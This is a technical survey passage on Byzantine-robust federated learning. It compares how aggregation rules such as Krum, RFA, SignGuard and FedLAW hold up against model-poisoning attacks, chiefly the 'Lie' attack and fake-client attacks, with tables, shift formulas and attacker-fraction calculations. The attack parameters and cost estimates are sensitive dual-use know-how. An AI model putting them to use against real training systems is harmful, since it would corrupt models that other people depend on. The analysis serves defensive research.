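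Zhang and colleagues report mean accuracy under the Lie attack across all defences, and mean accuracy for each defence across eight model-poisoning attacks. They do not report separate results for RFA, Krum or SignGuard under the Lie attack, so the table gives both kinds of average.

| Setting | Lie, mean of all defences | Plain average, mean of eight attacks | Krum, mean of eight attacks | RFA, mean of eight attacks | SignGuard, mean of eight attacks |
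|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedSGD, IID | 88.7% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 66.2% | 72.2% |
| MNIST, FedSGD, non-IID | 31.6% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| MNIST, FedOpt, IID | 53.1% | 75.1% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 95.5% |
| MNIST, FedOpt, non-IID | 56.8% | 56.5% | 45.8% | 44.9% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD, IID | 74.4% | 57.4% | 65.8% | 66.7% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD, non-IID | 57.7% | 51.1% | 43.9% | 63.4% | 44.5% |
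| CIFAR-10, FedOpt, IID | 74.9% | 63.5% | 73.7% | 67.6% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10, FedOpt, non-IID | 73.3% | 56.8% | 57.5% | 69.6% | 72.8% |

Apparently 24 of 50 clients were Byzantine in the FedSGD runs and 4 of 20 in the FedOpt runs, so only the FedOpt rows show accuracy when a fifth of the clients attack. In those rows, SignGuard did best of the four rules in three settings and was within 0.3 points of Krum in the fourth. Neither RFA nor Krum was consistently better than the other, and both did worse than plain averaging on non-IID MNIST data.

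SignGuard performed much less well under FedSGD. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data it averaged 44.5%, below plain averaging and 19 points below RFA. This is not surprising with 24 attackers, because SignGuard keeps the largest cluster of updates. If the clustering separates just three of the 26 honest updates from the rest, the 24 identical false updates outnumber the remaining 23. Zhang and colleagues say results were generally better under FedOpt because its several local steps make false updates easier to detect, but the smaller fraction of attackers could account for much of the improvement.

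On CIFAR-10, the Lie attack did almost no harm in this benchmark. In the FedSGD runs with IID data, mean accuracy across the aggregation rules was 74.7% without an attack and 74.4% with Lie. Unless gains under some rules offset losses under others, no rule can have lost more than about five points. In Xu and colleagues' test, which used the same network and dataset, Multi-Krum lost 51 points.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result to the small $z$ that the formula gives, and conclude that an attacker has to tune $z$ by hand. This explanation fits the FedOpt runs on CIFAR-10, where four attackers among 20 clients get a $z$ of only 0.16, but not the FedSGD runs if these had 24 attackers, because the formula then gives 1.43. It also doesn't explain why the attack cut mean accuracy on MNIST from 98.5% to 53.1% under FedOpt, where $z$ was again 0.16.

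Undertraining may partly explain the CIFAR-10 results. The highest average accuracy of any rule in any CIFAR-10 setting was 76.5% over the eight attacks, even though one of these attacks does little harm and Xu and colleagues reached 93% with ResNet-18. A model that stops improving well before its limit may never reach the stage where gradients are short enough for a small shift to outweigh them.

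### A comparison from 2026

The MNIST tests in *XFED*, the 2026 paper by Mouri and colleagues, also made 20 of the 100 clients Byzantine. Under the Lie attack, SignGuard still beat the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, but only by about two points, and it lost some accuracy. In the corresponding test by Xu and colleagues, SignGuard lost no accuracy, while Multi-Krum lost nine points.

The order was reversed under Min-Max, with SignGuard losing nearly three times as many points as Multi-Krum in the 2026 test. In Xu and colleagues' test, Min-Max had no effect on SignGuard and lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy by 46 points on MNIST. A different attack direction that leaves SignGuard's sign counts almost unchanged could explain the 2026 result.

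SignGuard's advantage under the Lie attack also appears in other researchers' tests, including those of Zhao and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and the FedOpt averages in FLPoison, which cover several attacks. These researchers did not reproduce SignGuard's near-perfect record against every elaborate attack.

### How papers implement the Lie attack

Much of the disagreement comes from tests that have the same name but follow different procedures. The most obvious difference is the size of the shift. The table compares the $z$ that several studies used with the value from the formula that divides by $n-m$.

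| Study | Byzantine clients | $z$ used | $z$ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch and colleagues, MNIST | 12 of 51 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| Baruch and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | about 10 of 51 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 of 50 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Xu, Zhang and Hu | 25 of 100 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Zhang and colleagues, FedOpt | 4 of 20 | formula | 0.16 |

For a parameter with a quadratic loss, the excess loss grows with the square of the shift. If the aggregation rule passes on the whole shift, $z = 1.5$ causes 25 times as much excess loss as $z = 0.3$. But a larger $z$ does not always make the attack stronger, because in the models used earlier, Multi-Krum accepts false updates at $0.3\sigma$ and rejects them at $1.5\sigma$. A result for the Lie attack is therefore hard to interpret without its $z$.

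Some papers also describe the attack misleadingly. Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) write in *FedIDM*, a defence that filters clients using small synthetic datasets, that the attacker injects "minimal noise" into each dimension of the average update. Their formula is the usual fixed shift, which accumulates over the rounds, whereas fresh random noise would mostly cancel out. A program based on the description instead of the formula would make the attack look almost harmless.

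Yang and colleagues also let the attackers act in only half of the rounds, chosen at random. In the example with a quadratic loss, this halves the average displacement of the parameter and cuts the excess loss to about a quarter. Their result for a given $z$ is therefore not comparable with one from a test in which the attackers act in every round.

Experiments that report the same momentum can also differ in where they apply it. Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both report momentum of 0.9, but only momentum at the clients reduces the spread that the Lie attack exploits. In Xu and colleagues' algorithm, clients send plain gradients, so momentum was probably applied after aggregation. Where momentum is applied can affect accuracy more than the choice of aggregation rule. In tests by Özfatura and colleagues, client momentum of 0.99 more than doubled RFA's accuracy under the Lie attack.

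The way researchers measure accuracy can also change the ranking. Xu and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues report the best accuracy during training, while Zhang and colleagues average over many attacks. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) identify six common pitfalls in testing federated learning defences: unfair metrics, naturally robust datasets, evenly distributed data, slowly converging algorithms, a narrow range of settings and naive attacks. The main SignGuard table includes strong attacks as well as naive ones, but all its results come from evenly distributed data.

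Xie and colleagues found that the Lie attack raised Multi-Krum's error by less than one point on each of five datasets. With plain averaging on MNIST, the error rose only from 2.1% to 2.3%, while accuracy fell by 15 points in the test by Xu and colleagues. Neither the attacker fraction nor the formula for $z$ suggests such a large gap. In the test by Xie and colleagues, a sixth of the clients were fake, not far below a fifth. With about 24 fake clients among 144 per round, the formula gives a $z$ of 0.23, close to the 0.3 used by Xu and colleagues. The model, batch size, step size and length of training all affect how far a shift of $0.3\sigma$ moves the model, but the two papers differ in several of these at once, so the reason the attack was harmless in one of them cannot be identified from their results.

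## Accuracy as the attacker fraction grows, and which fractions are realistic

In most of the tests described so far, about a fifth of the clients were Byzantine. A larger fraction strengthens the Lie attack in three ways: false updates make up more of what the server combines, the formula for $z$ allows a larger shift, and eventually the aggregation rule's guarantee no longer holds. Many experiments raise the fraction but keep $z$ constant, so they do not show how much the larger shift adds.

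### More weight and a larger shift

The table shows how many standard deviations a Lie attack moves the output of each of three rules, with $z$ either fixed at 0.3 or taken from the formula that divides by $n-m$. The values come from the equal-distance model with 50 clients. Like the other calculations in this section, they are illustrations, not published results.

| Byzantine clients | Plain average, fixed $z$ | Plain average, formula | Geometric median, fixed $z$ | Geometric median, formula | Krum, fixed $z$ | Krum, formula |
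|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.84 |

When the number of attackers rises from 5 to 20, their share of a plain average grows fourfold and the shift given by the formula grows about tenfold, so the average moves about 40 times as far. In an experiment with constant $z$, it would move only four times as far.

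If $z$ is held constant as the number of attackers grows, accuracy under Krum should stay flat, because Krum adopts the whole Lie update no matter how many clients send it. The geometric median stops moving once the attackers can pull it all the way to the false value, which takes between 10 and 15 of them at $z = 0.3$. A flat accuracy curve at constant $z$ is therefore weak evidence that a rule tolerates many attackers.

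### Where the guarantees end

The next table gives the largest number of Byzantine clients that each rule's conditions allow. The RFA limit applies when all clients have equal weight.

| Rule | Condition | 10 clients | 50 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulyan | $m \le (n-3)/4$ | 1 | 11 | 24 |
| Krum | $2m+2 < n$ | 3 | 23 | 48 |
| RFA | less than half of the weight | 4 | 24 | 49 |
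| SignGuard | $n \ge 2m+1$ | 4 | 24 | 49 |

The rules fail for different reasons. Bulyan runs out of updates to select and trim. RFA's error bound grows without limit as the attackers' share of the weight approaches half. The bound multiplies the spread of the honest updates by 6 when the attackers hold 40% of the weight, and by 26 when they hold 48%.

SignGuard fails if its clustering splits the honest clients too finely. If all the attackers send the same vector, the main honest cluster stays larger than theirs as long as it loses at most $n-2m-1$ members. With 50 clients, it can lose 29 of the 40 honest clients when ten attack, but only 9 of 30 when 20 attack. SignGuard-Sim discarded about 23% of the honest updates in the test with ten attackers. At that rate it would discard about seven of 30 honest clients' updates, close to the limit of nine.

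### What the experiments found

Baruch and colleagues varied the attacker fraction on CIFAR-10 up to 25%, Bulyan's approximate limit, with a constant shift of $1\sigma$. With 5% attackers, Krum's accuracy fell by 33% in relative terms. At 10%, the attack seriously reduced accuracy under every rule except the plain average, and the losses grew with the fraction.

With two or three attackers among 51 clients, the Lie formula gives a $z$ of at most 0.05, so the shift in the 5% test was at least 20 times larger than the formula allows. Krum can still accept a shift of that size, but two or three clients can barely move a median, however far they shift their values.

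Xu and colleagues tested SignGuard-Sim, the median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and DnC on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 50 clients of which 10% to 40% were Byzantine. SignGuard-Sim lost little accuracy at any fraction, while the other rules lost more as the fraction grew. Multi-Krum still resisted sign flipping well on CIFAR-10, and they suggest this may be because they gave it the exact number of attackers.

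The experiments apparently kept $z$ at its default of 0.3. With 20 attackers the formula allows 0.84, so the test probably understates the harm the Lie attack can do to the median when 40% of clients are attackers. It is less likely to overstate SignGuard's robustness, because a larger shift makes the signs more lopsided and so easier for SignGuard to detect. In the earlier numerical example, a Lie update with $z = 0.3$ had 7% positive coordinates, and one with $z = 0.84$ would have almost none.

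*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures for Krum and RFA. The paper's own rule, FedLAW, learns how much weight to give each client. In each round, the server adjusts the weights to reduce the weighted loss the model would have after its next step. It caps each weight and lets at most $s$ clients have nonzero weight. If $s = n-m$ and the cap is $1/(n-m)$, the server has to drop exactly $m$ clients and weight the others equally.

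Parsa and colleagues simulated 200 clients in ten groups, one for each MNIST digit. Each training image went to its own digit's group with probability 0.6 (moderate skew) or 0.9 (strong skew), and otherwise to one of the other groups. The table shows mean test accuracy over five runs under the Lie attack.

| Rule | Moderate skew, 20% Byzantine | Moderate, 30% | Moderate, 40% | Strong skew, 10% Byzantine | Strong, 30% | Strong, 40% |
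|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 92.6% | 91.9% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 86.9% | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 92.1% | 90.7% | 87.6% | 88.9% | 81.8% | 56.7% |
| RFA | 91.7% | 90.9% | 89.2% | 89.7% | 82.3% | 55.5% |
| Krum | 90.9% | 88.1% | 39.5% | 89.5% | 26.6% | 11.6% |
| Bulyan | 91.4% | 89.4% | 50.2% | 88.8% | 58.9% | 21.2% |
| FedLAW | 92.2% | 90.7% | 86.9% | 90.2% | 86.3% | 70.1% |

Accuracy changes little with up to 20% attackers, then falls steeply for some rules. If the attackers followed the formula that divides by $n-m$, their shift grew from $0.13\sigma$ at 10% to $0.93\sigma$ at 40%, which would help explain the shape of the curve. Strong skew makes the fall much worse, which may be because it widens the spread of the honest updates, and the attack scales its shift by that spread. With 40% attackers, strong skew lowered RFA's accuracy by 34 points but the plain average's by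 only 6.

A defense's accuracy can collapse before the number of attackers reaches its formal limit, or stay high after the limit is passed. Krum's accuracy fell to 39.5% with 80 attackers among 200 clients and moderate skew, although its condition allows 98. Bulyan still reached 89.4% with 60 attackers, more than the 49 its condition allows. With 80 attackers, Bulyan's accuracy averaged 50.2% with a standard deviation of 34 points, so the average probably combines runs that trained well with runs that failed.

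Krum's results at low attacker fractions support the argument that a weak Lie update can estimate the honest mean better than one honest client's update. With moderate skew, Krum reached about 86% accuracy under label flipping at every attacker fraction, presumably because it kept selecting honest clients. Under the Lie attack, it reached 90.9% with 20% attackers. With strong skew and 10% attackers, Krum's accuracy was 13 points higher under the Lie attack than under label flipping. The Lie attack seems to have improved Krum's accuracy until the shift became large enough to do harm.

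Plain averaging had the best accuracy in the table, or came within 0.1 points of it, in all six settings. This weakens Parsa and colleagues' claim that FedLAW is consistently more accurate than existing methods. With strong skew and 40% attackers, FedLAW was also 12 points less accurate than centred clipping, which kept 81.6%. But FedLAW protects against a wider range of attacks. When 40% of the clients reversed their gradients, plain averaging fell to 10.0% at both levels of skew, while FedLAW kept 91.6% and 87.4%.

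MNIST is an easy test for RFA. In the non-IID CIFAR-10 tests of Özfatura et al., only three Lie attackers among 25 clients halved RFA's accuracy. None of the studies by Baruch et al., Xu et al. or Parsa et al. compares RFA with SignGuard over a range of attacker fractions, or reports how RFA's accuracy under ByzMean changes with the fraction.

### When the server misjudges the number of attackers

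Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and DnC all need an estimate of $m$, which a real server has no reliable way to get. Yue and colleagues note that the proportion of attackers can also change during training. The earlier experiments did not vary the server's estimate separately from the true number, so the next table is calculated. In it, 10 of 50 clients are Byzantine and send either a Lie update at $0.3\sigma$ or identical, enormous values. The number of updates Multi-Krum averages is $n$ minus the assumed number of attackers.

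| Attackers the server assumes | Trimmed mean, Lie | Trimmed mean, huge values | Multi-Krum, Lie | Multi-Krum, huge values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08σ | no limit | 0.07σ | no limit |
| 10 | 0.10σ | 0.42σ | 0.08σ | 0 |
| 15 | 0.14σ | 0.35σ | 0.09σ | 0 |
| 20 | about 0.2σ | 0.32σ | 0.10σ | 0 |

If the server assumes too few attackers, some of the huge values from crude attacks survive and can ruin the model in one round. If it assumes too many, it removes those values but also discards more honest updates. The Lie updates stay near the middle, so they gain influence and increase the model's error.

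Similarly, if the server assumes 23 attackers instead of the actual ten, the largest shift that Krum accepts rises from $1.27\sigma$ to $1.46\sigma$ in the equal-distance model.

RFA, the coordinate-wise median and SignGuard avoid this setting. Yue and colleagues caution that a rule that needs no information about the attack can still depend on assumptions about it. For example, a limit on the length of updates assumes that attackers change the length noticeably.

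### When few clients take part in each round

Random sampling, which probably caused RFA's failures with small groups, can give attackers a far larger share of one round than of the whole population. If the server picks $k$ of $N$ clients, of which $M$ are Byzantine, the number $X$ of Byzantine clients in the round follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{M}{x}\binom{N-M}{k-x}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

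Suppose that 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server picks ten for each round. An average round includes two Byzantine clients. The probability of picking none is 9.5%, one 26.8%, two 31.8%, three 20.9% and four 8.4%, which leaves 2.5% for five or more. Attackers would therefore make up at least half of the group in about 25 of 1,000 rounds. The table compares this with smaller numbers of attackers, using the limits for ten clients given earlier.

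| Byzantine clients out of 100 | Rounds beyond Bulyan's limit (2 or more) | Rounds beyond Krum's limit (4 or more) | Rounds with half or more Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 64% | 11% | 2.5% |

The damage from such a round depends on the attack. If half of the group sends the same enormous vector, even a median can end up arbitrarily far away, and a single round is enough to destroy the model. The Lie attack does less damage because its formula gives a shift of $0.84\sigma$ when five of ten clients are attackers, and no shift when one or two are. In the example with 20 Byzantine clients, an attacker who followed the formula strictly would do harm in only 32% of rounds. This fits Shejwalkar's finding that the Lie attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 9.3 points instead of 22.8 when the server sampled ten of 50 clients.

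Krum is an exception because one Lie client in the group can be enough. At least one Byzantine client takes part in 90% of rounds if 20 of the 100 clients are Byzantine, and in 10% of rounds if only one is. In the equal-distance model, Krum adopts that single client's update whenever it takes part, so 1% of the clients determines 10% of all steps.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* uses the same setting, with ten of 100 clients selected each round. It argues that this random selection makes attacks much harder than in the many experiments that put a fixed number of attackers in every round. By its calculation, an adversary must control 71 of the 100 clients to have at least four attackers in 99% of rounds. The calculation uses the binomial distribution, which would let the server pick the same client twice in a round. If the ten clients are all different, 69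 are enough, which is still implausible.

However, an untargeted attack does not need four attackers in nearly every round. The Lie attack's shifts accumulate, so a round without attackers delays the damage but does not undo all of it.

The benchmark also calculates that the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds is 0.001% when the server picks a tenth of the clients, but this is the chance for one particular client. If ten of the 100 clients are Byzantine and work together, the chance that at least one of them takes part in each of the five rounds is about 13%.

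### Arguments for small fractions

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that production systems face far smaller attacker fractions than most experiments assume, mainly because they have so many devices. In a system with ten million phones, an attacker would have to control two million to reach 20% of the clients, and 10,000 to reach even 0.1%.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* makes a similar case and recommends testing with 1% to 10% of clients Byzantine, picked at random. It notes that compromising many devices is expensive. It also describes reading honest updates before sending malicious ones as impractical, because attackers would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might miss the round's deadline. That objection does not apply to a Lie attacker who uses only its own clients' updates.

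The benchmark's measurements support its case only indirectly. They compare backdoor attacks under ideal conditions with the same attacks under random selection, unequal data, slow devices and unreliable connections. Several attacks became weaker or less stable, but others remained effective on image and text data. The published results omit untargeted attacks because that part of the evaluation was incomplete. The benchmark's proposed measure for these attacks is the average loss of accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds, which would reveal a late collapse that the best accuracy during training would miss.

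Small fractions greatly weaken the Lie attack against a median. With very many clients and a small attacker fraction $\theta$, the formula that divides by $n-m$ gives

$$z \approx 1.25\,\theta$$

With 1% attackers, the shift is about $0.013\sigma$, compared with $0.32\sigma$ at 20%. For a parameter with a quadratic loss, the excess loss at 1% is about 600 times smaller.

Simply limiting the length of each update gives similar protection against large ones. Suppose 100 clients take part in each round, honest updates are mostly noise of length $D$, and the server shortens longer updates to $D$. The random error in the average is about $0.1D$ per round and grows to $0.1D\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. If a fraction $\theta$ of clients are attackers who always push in the same direction, they contribute up to $\theta D T$. With 20% attackers, this push already exceeds the accumulated error in the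 first round. With 1%, it takes 100 rounds to match the error, and with 0.1% it takes 10,000. The estimate leaves out the honest gradient, which counteracts the push as the model moves.

Without any such limit, a small fraction of attackers offers no protection, because one client can set a plain average to any vector. Many systems may be in this position. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* lists 14 platforms for deploying or simulating federated learning, and only three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, offer robust rules such as Krum or Bulyan. The paper's table lists no security guarantee for the other 11, though a company could add its own checks to any of them.

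Using Krum as the robust rule would undo much of the benefit of a small attacker fraction. If 1% of a large population is Byzantine and the server picks 100 clients per round, at least one attacker takes part in 63% of rounds. With $z = 0.3$, Krum's output would then move by about $0.19\sigma$ per round on average in the equal-distance model, 15 times as far as a median's would under the formula's shift. At 0.1%, an attacker takes part in about 10% of rounds.

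### Fake clients

The estimate of what an attack costs changes if the attacker does not have to break into real devices. Cao and Gong (2022) proposed such an attack in *MPAF*. The attacker registers fake clients and chooses a model $w'$ that classifies badly, for example one with random parameters. In each round, every fake client sends

$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current model and $\lambda$ is a scale factor. The fake clients need no training data and no access to honest updates, and they do not have to communicate during training, because they all aim at the same $w'$.

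With a plain average, this update alone moves the model a fraction $\theta\lambda$ of the way to $w'$ in each round. If 1% of the clients are fake, $\lambda = 100$ replaces the model with $w'$ in one step, apart from the contribution of the honest clients. Such a large $\lambda$ makes the updates very long, so limiting their length defeats the one-step version. The attacker then needs more fake clients, more rounds or a less conspicuous attack. PoisonedFL is a less conspicuous attack that defeated most defences on CIFAR-10 with one fake client for every 20 genuine ones.

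Fake clients can also send a larger share of the updates than their share of the registered clients. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* stresses that genuine phones drop out when they are slow or lose their connection, but phones simulated on a fast computer need not. If 5% of the registered clients are fake and half of the genuine ones fail to deliver their updates, the fake ones send 9.5% of the updates that arrive. The benchmark counts unreliable devices among the obstacles to an attack, but here they would nearly double the attacker's share.

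To control 5% of a system with ten million phones, an attacker needs about 500,000 fake ones, and each must pass the server's checks on new participants. Even if each fake client costs little, the total cost grows with the size of the system. An attacker can therefore reach 5% or more of clients more easily in a small service with open registration than in one with millions of verified phones.

Institutions are hard to fake, but a group of them has so few members that one compromised member makes up a large fraction. Parsa and colleagues designed FedLAW for this setting, in which a moderate number of hospitals or banks take part in every round. Among ten hospitals, one compromised server is an attacker fraction of 10%, and two are 20%. The Lie formula gives no shift at either fraction, so a median would be fairly safe from the attack as originally defined. Krum would still be vulnerable,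 because a Lie update from a single hospital can be enough to control it.
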